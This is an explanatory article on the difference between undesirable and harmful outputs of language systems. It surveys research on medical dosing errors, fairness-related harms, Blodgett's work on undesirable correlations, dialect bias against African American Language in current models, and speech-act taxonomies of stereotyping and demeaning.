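# Harmful and undesirable outputs in language technology

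## What do "undesirable" and "harmful" mean when said of a language system?

Language technology is software that processes or produces human language, such as chatbots, translators, speech recognisers and content filters. People complain that its replies are long-winded, rude or false, or that it works worse for speakers of one dialect than for speakers of another. Researchers have called many of these faults "bias", but the terms "undesirable" and "harmful" help distinguish them. An output is undesirable when someone with a stake in the system would prefer that it did not appear. It is harmful when one can say who is worse off because of it, in what way, and why that matters. Many outputs are both, but an output can be either one without the other.

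### A wordy answer and a wrong dose

Suppose one chatbot writes three paragraphs in answer to a question that needs a single word. Another gives the wrong dose of a medicine, and someone takes it.

Wordiness is easy to measure. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) uses 304 prompts for which a short reply is enough: factual questions such as the capital of Australia, requests for one line of code, and near-empty messages that call only for a brief "what do you need?". Borisov, Gröger and colleagues set the shortest correct and clear answer to each prompt, then counted how many characters longer each model's reply was. Across 76 models, the typical excess varied by about a factor of ten. The extra text takes readers' time and attention, uses electricity, and raises the bill for customers who pay by the amount of text. These effects are real but small per reply,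 and the paper relies on earlier research for the effect on readers, since its own test measures length.

A wrong dose can harm someone, but whether it does depends on what happens next. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), from the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found errors in the dosing of a heart medicine when they examined OpenEvidence, a search and decision-support tool for clinicians. One dose was dangerously high, but in a test no patient receives it. In the case behind the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1166*, a 60-year-old man spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. He had replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide, and reported doing so after consulting ChatGPT. In May 2026 a family sued OpenAI over a student's overdose, which they blame on ChatGPT's advice about mixing substances,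 according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). The family's claim is an allegation, and the hospital case rests partly on the patient's own account, but both concern something that happened to a person.

System behaviour is what a system does, described without judging it, including its outputs, scores, refusals and errors. For example, "the reply ran to 900 characters" and "the reply named a dose of 40 milligrams" both describe behaviour. Impact is the effect of a behaviour on people, which can range from wasting a minute of their time to damaging their health. Impact also depends on other people's decisions. A pharmacist may catch a wrong dose, or the patient may never read it. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses or is affected by a system, including people who never chose to use it. When a doctor asks a chatbot about a prescription,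 the patient is a stakeholder who may not know that the chatbot was involved.

"Undesirable" and "harmful" are normative words, meaning that they concern what is good, bad, right or wrong rather than what is the case. Even the count of surplus characters is partly normative, because somebody had to judge how much text was enough. Borisov and colleagues rewrote or dropped prompts when their reviewers kept disagreeing about this.

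A study from Leipzig rated the quality of chatbot answers separately from their potential harm. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) asked four chatbots whether the medicines of 100 elderly patients needed adjusting for their kidney function. They put each case in English and in German, and repeated everything eight days later, which gave 1,600 answers. Answers gained quality points for completeness, correct dosing and suitable references, and lost points for unnecessary information. The harm rating covered what could happen if a physician received the answer as pharmaceutical advice, on a World Health Organization scale from no harm to death.

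Raters saw no possible harm in the median answer, but for the eight patients with severely reduced kidney function, the average rating reached "mild" for all four chatbots. These ratings of "possible" harm are predictions, since nobody followed the advice. The answers date from October 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current models, but the study's two-scale design should remain useful for longer.

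Shortening an answer can also make it less safe. A developer who trims replies to please impatient readers could cut information that a patient needs. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of 1,100 medical consultation tasks, acting directly on the systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

### Kinds of fairness-related harm

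A wrong dose can injure anyone, but much of the research on language technology concerns harms that fall unequally on social groups, which researchers call fairness-related harms. Talat and Blodgett (2025) sort these into four kinds in their reference entry *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*.

Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between groups. One example is content moderation that disproportionately penalises posts in African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English spoken mainly by Black people in the United States. AAL speakers may lose the chance to participate fully online. Representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists, as when text generators routinely misgender transgender and non-binary people. Quality-of-service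 harm arises when a system works less well for some groups than for others. For instance, Black users of some products have to work harder than white users to get the same results.

The remaining kind, experiential or psychological harm, concerns how an encounter with a system affects a person's thoughts and feelings. Talat and Blodgett cite a 2023 experiment by Wenzel and colleagues with voice assistants that misheard Black users more often than white users. The Black participants came away more self-conscious than the white participants, with lower self-esteem and a less positive mood. These effects resemble responses to everyday racial slights between people.

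Whether this is a new kind of harm or a new label is debatable. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 works and found strong agreement on how to define the other three. They placed frustration with a failing product, and the feeling of exclusion that comes with it, under quality of service, and they listed emotional harm again among harms between people. They warn that their categories overlap and that one system can produce several harms at once. The voice assistant, for example, wastes a speaker's time and may also lower the speaker's self-esteem. A separate heading is still useful because researchers can detect worse service by counting misheard words, but have to ask speakers to learn about their self-esteem.

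### Why "bias" was not enough

None of these definitions treats a difference between groups as a harm in itself. To object to a difference, one needs a reason why it is unjust or damaging. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, imagine a model that decides who should get flu shots first and puts older adults ahead of younger ones, and children ahead of adolescents. One could say that the model shows age bias, but the groups it favours are at higher risk from flu, and a model that ignored age would serve them worse.

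For years much of the research skipped that step. Researchers applied the term "racial bias" to word representations that placed names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words, and to programs that assigned a sentence a different emotional intensity when the name in it changed. They also applied it to toxicity classifiers, which score how offensive or abusive a text is, when these gave higher scores to tweets with features of AAL. Such a classifier could silence the people who write those tweets. The first two cases concern how a system handles names, and any harm to a person would be less direct.

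Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, collected these examples in a survey of 146 papers on "bias" in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science behind language technology. They searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for papers available before May 2020 with the keywords "bias" or "fairness". They excluded work on speech, papers that used the keywords in unrelated technical senses, and papers that used language software to study prejudice in society. They then followed citations to and from the remaining papers. They also checked leading conferences in neighbouring fields by hand and found no additional papers.

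The largest group, 54 papers, dealt with embeddings, the lists of numbers a program uses to represent words, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Users never see embeddings, which are several steps removed from any loss a person might suffer. Twenty papers dealt with coreference resolution, working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. Language modelling and dialogue accounted for 17, hate-speech detection for another 17, sentiment analysis for 15, machine translation for eight, and grammatical tagging and parsing for five. There were also 20 surveys and frameworks and 22 papers on other tasks. Some papers fell into more than one group.

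The four researchers then read every paper for its stated reason for studying bias and its proposed technique for measuring or reducing it. They sorted both into the same six categories.

| What the paper addressed | Papers with this motive | Papers with this technique |
|---|---|---|
| Representational harm other than stereotyping | 52 | 43 |
| Stereotypes about a social group | 50 | 58 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
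| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| "Bias" described vaguely or not at all | 23 | 0 |
| Overviews of the field and general frameworks | 20 | 20 |

A paper could fall into several categories, so the columns add up to more than 146. "Questionable correlations" are links between a system's behaviour and features of language typical of a social group. Blodgett's 2021 dissertation calls these links "undesirable correlations" and separates them from harms.

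Twenty-three papers, or 16%, gave only a vague motive or none. One said that NLP systems should not discriminate against people by demographic attributes, without explaining what it would mean for a system to discriminate. Blodgett and colleagues found no apparent normative concern in 32% of the papers, which often focused on accuracy instead. The same share, 47 papers, had questionable correlations as a motive, which suggests that the two groups largely coincide. Papers with a clear motive often had a gap too. They might warn that "problematic biases" would spread to hiring tools without saying what the problem would look like or who would suffer from it.

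The gap between motives and techniques is widest for allocational harm. Thirty papers gave unfair allocation as a reason for concern, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it, so at least 26 raised the concern and then worked on something else, often stereotyping. Sixteen percent of the papers paired an immediate representational harm with a more distant allocational one, typically that stereotypes in embeddings would one day distort the filtering of job applications. Many of these papers used the predicted effect to justify the study but never measured it. This leaves the claim about jobs untested. It also treats a demeaning stereotype as only a warning sign, whereas Blodgett and colleagues hold that representational harms matter in their own right.

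Their case study shows what a fuller account looks like. Earlier researchers had found that several language tools worked less well on text with features of AAL. Four of the papers reported only this difference in performance. Two others, on toxicity classifiers, described its consequences: readers may come to think worse of AAL, platforms may remove more of its speakers' posts, and speakers may have to change how they write. Blodgett and colleagues add why this is unjust. Many Americans have long treated AAL as bad English, and its speakers face discrimination as a result in schools, in the search for housing and in court. A classifier that marks their ordinary speech as offensive adds to that discrimination.

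The survey covers only the reasons that authors wrote down and the techniques that they proposed. A paper can be well or badly argued whether or not the behaviour it studied hurts anyone, and Blodgett and colleagues did not try to determine which behaviours do. They recommended that researchers draw on scholarship about language and social hierarchy, state their normative reasoning openly, and start from the experience of the communities that a system affects. They left open the central question of which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why.

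### What has changed since 2020

Clarity has improved less than one might hope. Five years after the 2020 survey, Talat and Blodgett still describe the field's conceptions of bias and fairness as often under-specified, inconsistent or lacking justification. Ghosh and Wilson examined 189 papers from four leading venues over ten years and found no working definition of "bias" in 155 of them, or 82%. This figure cannot show a trend, because the period includes years before the 2020 survey, and they did not accept a purely mathematical formula as a definition. More tellingly, they could identify only three papers that defined bias with explicit reference to the 2020 call.

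Researchers now distinguish more kinds of harm. In 2020 Blodgett and colleagues classed differences in performance between groups as representational harm, whereas Talat and Blodgett treat quality of service as a separate category and add experiential harm. Researchers have also tested some old assumptions about measurement. Bias scores taken from a model's internal representations often fail to correlate with scores taken from the application that uses the model. This weakens the argument behind many embedding papers, because a stereotype in the representations does not reliably predict what the finished product does.

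The systems have changed even more. A typical paper in the 2020 survey dealt with a tool for one task, and its authors could picture the user. Developers now present large language models as general-purpose, and Talat and Blodgett ask what fairness would mean for a model used as a tutor compared with one used to write stories or travel itineraries. Chatbots that act as companions or on behalf of their users raise further worries about consent, oversight and over-reliance, which need not involve any difference between groups. Some critics go further and argue that a system can treat every group alike and still do harm. For example, software that supposedly reads emotions can widen surveillance even if it appears fair.

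An output can therefore cause harm even if it treats people equally and satisfies its user. Whether someone dislikes an output is a separate question from whether it makes someone worse off. The man who replaced his salt with bromide presumably had little objection to the idea when he acted on it, while a reader may resent a padded answer that wastes only two seconds. Dislike and harm are harder to separate when the harm is psychological, because the hurt may itself be the injury. How closely they overlap depends on how one defines harm. Ratings and complaints can show that people dislike an output, but to show harm, one has to identify who was affected, what changed for them, and why that change counts as being for the worse.

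## How did Blodgett separate undesirable correlations from harms?

Su Lin Blodgett, first author of the 2020 survey, returned to its questionable correlations in her doctoral dissertation, *Sociolinguistically Driven Approaches for Just Natural Language Processing* (2021). The dissertation lists six kinds of representational harm and leaves out the correlations, which in her view have little moral content of their own.

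Blodgett calls it an undesirable correlation when a system's output varies with the social group that the input mentions, or with language associated with a social group, and a designer, user or any other stakeholder may dislike this. Nobody has to be worse off for the term to apply.

### Two ways to find a correlation

A common test is to change one word in a sentence and check whether the output changes. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) used this test on programs that estimate how positive or emotional a text is. They made 8,640 sentences by filling eleven templates with first names or phrases such as "my daughter" and "my son", and in most cases a word for an emotion. Fifty teams in a competition ran their programs on the sentences without knowing the purpose of the sentences, and submitted 219 sets of scores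 between 0 and 1.

Blodgett's example of such a pair is "This woman feels angry" and "This man feels angry". Kiritchenko and Mohammad reasoned that a program should find equal anger in both. For each submission, they compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and another 144 for names, with one name common among African Americans and the other among European Americans.

Most submissions tended to score one gender's version higher, but only slightly. Of the 46 that predicted anger, 21 tended to score the female version higher, 13 the male version, and 12 had no consistent direction. Among the 21, when the female version scored higher, the average gap was 0.019. The 12 with no consistent direction had larger gaps, of about 0.04, but these went both ways and cancelled out.

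Some results matched racial stereotypes. Many systems gave higher anger, fear and sadness scores to sentences with African American names. But Blodgett points out that the test registers any difference, whether or not it fits a stereotype. She wants to know where companies use such systems, what happens to the scores, and which decisions depend on them.

Her other example concerns single words. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, counted how often each ordinary word appears near female words such as "she" and "woman", and how often near male ones. In one version "near" means within ten words on either side. The score of a word w is

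score(w) = log( p(w|f) / p(w|m) )

where p(w|f) is the probability of finding w near female words and p(w|m) the probability of finding it near male words. To see how this works, suppose that a small collection of text has equal numbers of female and male words, with 1,000 ordinary words near each set. The counts below are invented, and the scores use natural logarithms.

| Word | Times near female words | Times near male words | Ratio | Score |
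|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1.39 |
| doctor | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| window | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

A positive score means that the word appears more often near female words, and a negative score means that it appears more often near male words. Bordia and Bowman measured these scores in three text collections and in the output of language models trained on them, then changed the training to bring the scores closer to zero.

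Blodgett calls this a very strong measure, because it implies that ideally no ordinary word would lean towards either gender. The measure also ignores the meaning of the text. A report on how badly hospitals pay their nurses, most of whom are women, may help those women, but it raises the score for "nurse" just as a joke that demeans them as silly girls does.

### Reasons to fix a correlation that harms nobody

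Blodgett does not tell developers to ignore these correlations, since they may be signs that a model overgeneralises, has learned accidental patterns in its training data, can be fooled by a small change in wording, or is unreliable. She gives no examples at this point, but the papers she discusses contain several.

*Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) illustrates overgeneralisation with a set of image captions in which 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mention women. Standard models trained on these captions exaggerated the pattern, predicting women in 63% of kitchen scenes.

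Accidents of training data can have more dramatic effects. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. In training data of this kind, "gay" appears unusually often in comments that people have marked as toxic, so a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. A classifier that relies on single words is also easy to fool, since an abusive writer can swap one word for another.

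The 12 anger predictors that favoured neither women nor men overall were still unreliable, because they gave different scores to sentences that expressed the same emotion. A customer who pays for such a program has good reason to complain even if it puts neither gender at a disadvantage.

### From a correlation to a harm

Papers that measure bias in this way usually imply that the correlation is a moral problem. Blodgett objects that this conclusion needs further argument. She says that before calling a correlation normatively undesirable, researchers should examine the task, the deployment context, the nature of the difference in scores or predictions, and the outcomes. She does not say how to weigh these factors.

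The task matters because some systems should respond to gender. For example, a system translating English into Spanish has to treat "she" and "he" differently. The deployment context determines who receives the output and what they use it for. The nature of the difference includes its size, its direction and whether it changes a final decision or only slightly changes a number. Without knowing what then happens to people, one cannot say who is worse off.

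Blodgett also considers a correlation more likely to be harmful if it corresponds to a real gap in how well the system works for different users, or if it fits a harmful association that already exists in society. Toxicity classifiers that mark AAL as offensive meet both conditions.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the two main studies, both from 2019. Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label AAL tweets as offensive. Thomas Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found the same kind of bias in all five. Blodgett counts these as findings about performance as well as correlation, because the classifiers wrongly flag harmless AAL tweets more often than other harmless tweets.

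She cautions that the program Sap and colleagues used to identify AAL can give a high score to a tweet that contains no AAL grammar. The program, which comes from her own earlier research, estimates how much of a tweet's vocabulary is typical of African American users. Sap and colleagues also found a similar effect in tweets by people who had stated their race, which makes the result more convincing.

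The other sign is present because of the long-standing prejudice against AAL. When a platform removes AAL posts or ranks them lower, the people who write them have less chance to raise their concerns, reach people in power or organise politically. These effects do not follow from a gap of 0.019 between two test sentences about an angry person.

Language identifiers, programs that detect which language a text is in, are a less obvious case because the label "not English" is hardly an insult. Blodgett's tests showed that these programs were more likely to misclassify tweets as non-English if the tweets had features of AAL. Anyone who uses such a program to collect English posts, whether to gauge public opinion or to train a new model, will therefore lose a disproportionate share of what AAL speakers wrote. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that AAL is often under-represented and misrepresented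 in the open text collections that developers use to train language models. Automated filters are one suspected cause.

### The six harms on her list

Blodgett derives her list of harms from research on how language helps keep some groups above others. She can therefore explain what is wrong with each harm, which she cannot do for a correlation alone.

| Harm | What it consists of | One of her examples |
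|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Denying that a socially meaningful category is relevant | A generated summary of an atrocity that does not name the group it targeted |
| Quality of service | Working less well for text by or about some groups | Automatic video captions with more errors for women and for Scottish speakers |
| Stereotyping | Spreading fixed, overgeneralised beliefs about a group | The language model GPT-3 continuing a passage about Muslims and a mosque with a suicide bombing |
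| Denigration and stigmatisation | Applying demeaning labels to people, or treating their way of speaking as inferior | A photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas |
| Erasure | Making groups, language varieties or points of view less visible | Hate-speech filters that remove posts because they mention disability |
| Public participation | Reducing people's ability to take part in public debate | A Facebook error that briefly stopped posts in Jinghpaw, a minority language of Myanmar |

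One behaviour can belong in several rows. For example, the toxicity classifier serves AAL speakers worse, stigmatises their language and keeps them out of public debate. Later taxonomies, including one she co-wrote, no longer classify all six as representational harms.

### One gap in two deployments

The effect of deployment is easiest to see if the gap in scores stays the same. Suppose staff at a phone company type a one-line note after each complaint, and a program scores the note for anger. In this example, with invented numbers, "This man feels angry about his bill" scores 0.72 and "This woman feels angry about her bill" scores 0.68.

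In one version of the story, the company uses the scores only for a monthly chart of how angry its customers are. If half the callers are women and their notes always score 0.04 too low, the average on the chart is 0.02 too low, which an analyst may want to correct. Staff deal with complaints in the order they arrive, so no customer waits longer because of the gap.

In the other version, notes that score 0.70 or more go into a same-day queue and the rest wait five days. The man gets an answer the same day, while the woman, who has the same complaint and is just as angry, waits five days. The rule delays every woman whose note would have scored at least 0.70 but less than 0.74 if it had said "man". If 80 out of 1,000 women's complaints fall in that range, 80 women wait for answers that men would get the same day.

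The program, the task and the scores are identical in both versions, so a paired-sentence test would give identical results. Even knowing the direction of the gap isn't enough to tell who is worse off. If the company took a high anger score as a sign of abuse and cut such calls short, the man would be worse off. The direction also varies between real systems. Among the anger predictors from 2018, those that tended to give women higher scores outnumbered those that tended to give men higher scores. Kiritchenko and Mohammad considered this kind of use, mentioning customer support that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's, but they tested only the scores.

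In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) makes a similar point about moderation. He tested a widely used toxicity model and found that it scored AAL text as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English. He worries less about the score than about the cut-off people set, because a cut-off that looks neutral turns the score into discrimination. It seems more accurate to blame the combination, since the same cut-off would treat both groups alike if the scores were sound, and no posts would be removed if nobody acted on the skewed scores.

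### Slurs and the case against equal scores

Blodgett raises the objection that even the monthly chart is not harmless. A program that scores "woman" and "man" differently treats gender as relevant to how angry a sentence is. Whichever word scores higher, this could reinforce the idea that such categories are meaningful. Blodgett accepts that there is a tension, but replies that the obvious remedy, making the outputs identical, can cause alienation.

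Her argument relies on the work of Garg and colleagues, who wanted toxicity classifiers to pass a test called counterfactual fairness. Take a sentence x and swap the identity word in it to get a new sentence x′. If f is the classifier's score, the test requires that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. For "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" this is plainly a sensible demand. Now apply it to "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People often use "gay" as an insult on internet forums, but not "straight". A classifier that has to score both sentences alike must either miss the insult or flag a remark that insults nobody.

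Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric, and warn that equal scores can hurt the more vulnerable group. Blodgett applies this point to slurs, many of which people direct only at particular groups. Insisting that a sentence with a slur is equally toxic whichever group it targets ignores how the word works and what those groups have experienced. The result is unjust because it treats groups in different situations alike.

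Her criticism is strongest against a rule with no exceptions. Garg and colleagues tested one such technique, called blindness, which replaces every identity word with the same placeholder, so the classifier gives both comments in a pair the same score even when the pair is asymmetric. They also tried enforcing similar scores only on comments that people had judged harmless, where they expected asymmetric pairs to be rarer. In principle, then, a developer can require equal scores for some pairs and not for others.

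The meaning of a slur depends on the speaker as well as the target. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight current systems, four general-purpose language models and four built for moderation, on posts containing three slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed and use with pride. None reliably agreed with community members' judgements, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. A moderator who ignores who is speaking will therefore silence some of the people the rule against slurs should protect.

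Blodgett's reply shows that equal outputs are not always the right remedy, but unequal outputs may still be harmful when two sentences express the same thing, as the sentences about the angry woman and the angry man do. For those sentences, the objection depends on whether anyone could learn anything about women from the difference. Nobody could do so from a monthly average for all customers. If the company published separate averages for men and women, readers might conclude that men are angrier, which would strengthen the objection.

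### Her criticism of Shah and colleagues

Shah and colleagues had tried to give the field a single definition of bias, based on two kinds of disparity. An outcome disparity exists when a model's predictions for a group are distributed differently from an "ideal distribution", which researchers choose to suit the application. An error disparity exists when the model makes larger errors for one group than for another, where the error is |Y − Ŷ|, the distance between the true value Y and the prediction Ŷ. In a well-known example, programs trained on Wall Street Journal articles to label nouns, verbs and other parts of speech make more mistakes the less a writer resembles the newspaper's typical writers of the 1980s and 1990s.

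In the kitchen captions, the size of the model's error depends on the ideal chosen. If the ideal is the 58% in the training data, a model that predicts women 63% of the time is off by five percentage points. If the ideal is an even split, the same model is off by 13 points and the training data are off by eight. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not determine which ideal is right, and they expect that people will sometimes disagree on moral grounds.

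Blodgett matches outcome disparity with her undesirable correlations and error disparity with quality of service. One of her two complaints is that some harms do not fit the definition at all. For example, a digital assistant with a female voice that answers sexual harassment coyly reinforces an expectation that women in service jobs should be docile, and no set of predicted labels captures that harm.

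Other harms fit the definition, but the definition does not explain why they are harmful. The toxicity classifier has an error disparity because it makes more mistakes on AAL. A classifier that made more mistakes on tweets about gardening would have one too, and |Y − Ŷ| does not distinguish the two cases. The mistakes on AAL are alarming because they continue a long history of discrimination against its speakers.

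She also finds the framework's account of causes too narrow. Shah and colleagues trace bias to the labels, the choice of training examples, models that exaggerate patterns, and the numerical representations of words. All four lie in the data or the model, and Blodgett would also look for the social causes behind them. A 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, which *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* summarises, lends her some support. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAL as toxic, so the faulty labels had a social cause.

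The two positions are closer than this criticism suggests. Shah and colleagues say that bias is not bad in itself, that a model can be biased in one application and unbiased in another, and that annotators' preconceptions can distort labels. Their framework helps engineers find where a disparity enters the system, but it does not explain why a particular disparity is wrong, which is the question Blodgett wants researchers to answer first.

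### How current models treat AAL

The problem persists in models newer than the systems in Blodgett's examples. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, pairs of short texts with the same content in AAL and in standard American English, and asked yes-or-no questions about each text. On average, the models were 77 percentage points less likely to call the tone of the AAL version professional, about 30 points less likely to call its writer hireable, and 15 points more likely to find anger in the text. All 19 models showed these differences in the same direction, and 18 also rated the AAL versions as more toxic, with an average gap of nine points.

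Törnberg also tested names by changing only the name in a short biography. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names. He suspects that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to check, but not bias against dialect. An auditor who tested only names would conclude that these models do not disadvantage Black applicants, but an applicant who wrote in AAL could still be disadvantaged. The dialect test used only 35 pairs of texts, which Törnberg constructed by adding features of AAL, so its exact figures may not hold for everyday writing.

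Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 real AAL tweets, each paired with a paraphrase in standard English. Three models rated the tweets on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The AAL versions generally received less favorable ratings, and the gap widened when a model saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the standard measure of the gap grew by 52% on average. Some other Llama models did not show this increase consistently. Where the increase does occur, the deployment context affects both the correlation and its consequences. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may get a more biased answer than one who asks about each applicant separately.

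Some differences in how models treat dialects are harder to classify. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six models gave a tweet the same sentiment label in AAL and in standard English. A mismatch might come from a poor translation, so the researchers also translated each standard version back into AAL and kept only the posts for which a model gave both AAL versions the same label. Between 13% and 48% of these posts, depending on the model, still got a different label in standard English. Two of the models, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1, also often changed their label between the two AAL versions, so they were unreliable even within one dialect. The label changes are an undesirable correlation in Blodgett's sense. Whether they are also a harm depends on what the label is used for, because a changed label may be better or worse for the writer.

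A gap in performance is easier to interpret. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave several families of models, including GPT-5.5, the same problems in mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning, and found weaker reasoning on the AAL versions in every family. A student who writes in AAL is thus more likely to get a wrong answer. Yang also found that AAL text needs an average of 0.07 more tokens per word, or about 70 more in a text of 1,000 words. Tokens are the pieces into which a model divides text. Many providers charge by the token, so writing in AAL can cost slightly more, but this is a much smaller harm than a wrong answer.

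### The limits of her claim

Blodgett's category covers only outputs that vary with social groups. A padded answer or a wrong dose of medicine need not involve any group, and she does not discuss such failures under this heading. Contrasting undesirable and harmful outputs in general therefore extends her argument. Much of it still applies, because one can ask about the task, deployment and outcomes of any failure. Her two warning signs apply less well, since one compares groups of users and the other concerns prejudice.

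Her list of harms is also incomplete, as she says. It leaves out allocational harm, which she treats as a separate category, and generated text that misleads people, radicalises them or encourages them to hurt themselves.

A more difficult problem is that she holds performance gaps to a lower standard than correlations. For a correlation, she wants to know about deployment and outcomes before calling it a harm. Yet she says that quality-of-service harms arise whenever a system performs worse for some groups or on text about them. A language identifier that misclassifies AAL therefore counts as harmful regardless of what happens to the misclassified posts. One defence is that a person who gets worse service has already lost something, whereas a test sentence about an angry woman involves no user. This works for a speaker whose captions are garbled, but it is weaker for a gap that researchers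 measure on stored tweets with a program that nobody has used yet.

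## Does the harm lie in the output or in its effect on people?

Writers on language technology use the word "harm" both for facts about a program, such as a performance gap on stored tweets, and for effects on people, such as a viewer missing part of a lecture because the captions were garbled. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) complain that the literature uses the word for types of system behaviour, for the impacts of that behaviour, and for the wider effects on society of building or deploying a system.

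Whether the harm lies in the output or in its effect determines what evidence is needed to show it. Suppose a chatbot tells a teenager that gay men are not very masculine. If the sentence itself is the harm, one only has to show that the chatbot produced it and that it is a stereotype. If the harm is the effect on the teenager, one also needs to know whether the teenager believed the sentence, felt hurt by it or laughed at it. Showing a wider effect, such as growing contempt for gay men, would take evidence about many people over several years and a way to separate the chatbot's influence from that of films, families and classmates. A company that halves the number of such sentences can therefore truthfully report fewer "harmful outputs" without knowing whether anyone is better off.

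### Asking for the salt

Corvi and colleagues at Microsoft Research distinguish behaviour from impact using speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in lectures published in 1962. Its starting point is that people do things by speaking, such as promising, warning or insulting.

When someone asks "Can you pass the salt?", the locutionary act is uttering those words in that order, and the illocutionary act is making a request. The illocutionary effect is that the hearer now faces a request. "This food needs salt!" can make the same request, so the wording does not settle which illocutionary act the speaker performs. The perlocutionary effects are whatever then happens in the world. The request does not determine these, since the hearer may pass the salt, throw it, or hand over the pepper instead.

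A chatbot has no intentions, so readers can't use them to work out what its words mean. Corvi and colleagues argue that the words get their meaning from uptake, which is a human reader's recognition of them as, for example, a request or an insult. Readers can do this because the output follows the conventions of human speech.

In these terms, a system's behaviour consists of illocutionary acts and their illocutionary effects, and its impacts are perlocutionary effects. Corvi and colleagues classify all harms from text-generating systems as impacts.

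### Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing

Stereotyping is therefore something a system does, distinct from the harm. Corvi and colleagues define three acts this way, with examples from a large collection of machine-written sentences.

| Act | How it treats a social group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Presents members as alike and different from outsiders, and makes a trait the mark of truly belonging | "Gay men are not very masculine" |
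| Demeaning | Sets the group apart in a way that lowers its standing, without making a trait the mark of belonging | "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" |
| Erasing | Makes the differences between groups look smaller or fewer than they are | "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing" |

They divide the three acts into 36 patterns, which helps people label outputs. Calling the members of a group babies, asking why they are always whining and saying they need discipline are different patterns with the same illocutionary effect, since each treats adults as children. A stereotype can also be flattering, as when someone praises a minority for its supposed diligence.

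On this account, the harm is the entrenchment, or strengthening, of a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some people or groups more power, status, resources or opportunities than others. To entrench a hierarchy, a sentence must draw attention to it. It must also do at least one of four things: present the ranking as right, offer a reason for it, encourage people to act on it, or try to change which groups it contains. Asking where the local gay community likes to go out does none of the four, nor does remarking that gay people may face discrimination at work, but "Gay people don't belong here" encourages exclusion. This test is finer than counting which words appear near "she" and "he" because it takes account of what a sentence does with the group it mentions.

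Corvi and colleagues also separate effects by when they occur. First-order effects occur as the system produces the output, and second-order effects come later. Changes in people's beliefs or feelings can be either. Entrenchment is always first-order, they argue, because reproducing a picture of the world that includes a harmful hierarchy already reinforces that hierarchy.

Corvi and colleagues use this scheme to rearrange Blodgett's list of six harms. Her "alienation" becomes a pattern of erasure, since she defines both in terms of ignoring something socially meaningful. They move public participation to the effects. When a filter deletes a post written in AAL, the deletion is system behaviour, but whether the writer then withdraws from public debate also depends on the writer, the platform and the audience. They conclude that nobody can measure lost participation from outputs alone, and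 suggest following people's behaviour over time under different conditions.

They classify quality of service as an effect too. Worse service "enacts" a hierarchy, meaning that it distributes resources or opportunities along the hierarchy's lines, whereas a stereotype expresses a view about a group. The effect is often immediate. For example, a Scottish speaker gets worse service as soon as garbled captions appear. An unfair loan decision, however, may come weeks after the system's output if a human reviewer has to approve it first.

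### Ten thousand unread stories

The claim that entrenchment happens when a system generates the output is hard to defend for outputs that nobody reads. Suppose an engineer tests a model's speed by having it write 10,000 short stories, many with stereotyped characters, and deletes them without opening the file. If the claim is right, generating the stories made several social hierarchies slightly more secure. It is hard to say how, since nobody's beliefs, status or opportunities have changed.

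The claim is also hard to reconcile with Corvi and colleagues' account of meaning. If an output's meaning depends on a reader's uptake, the deleted stories never acquired meaning, and it is doubtful that they amounted to acts of stereotyping.

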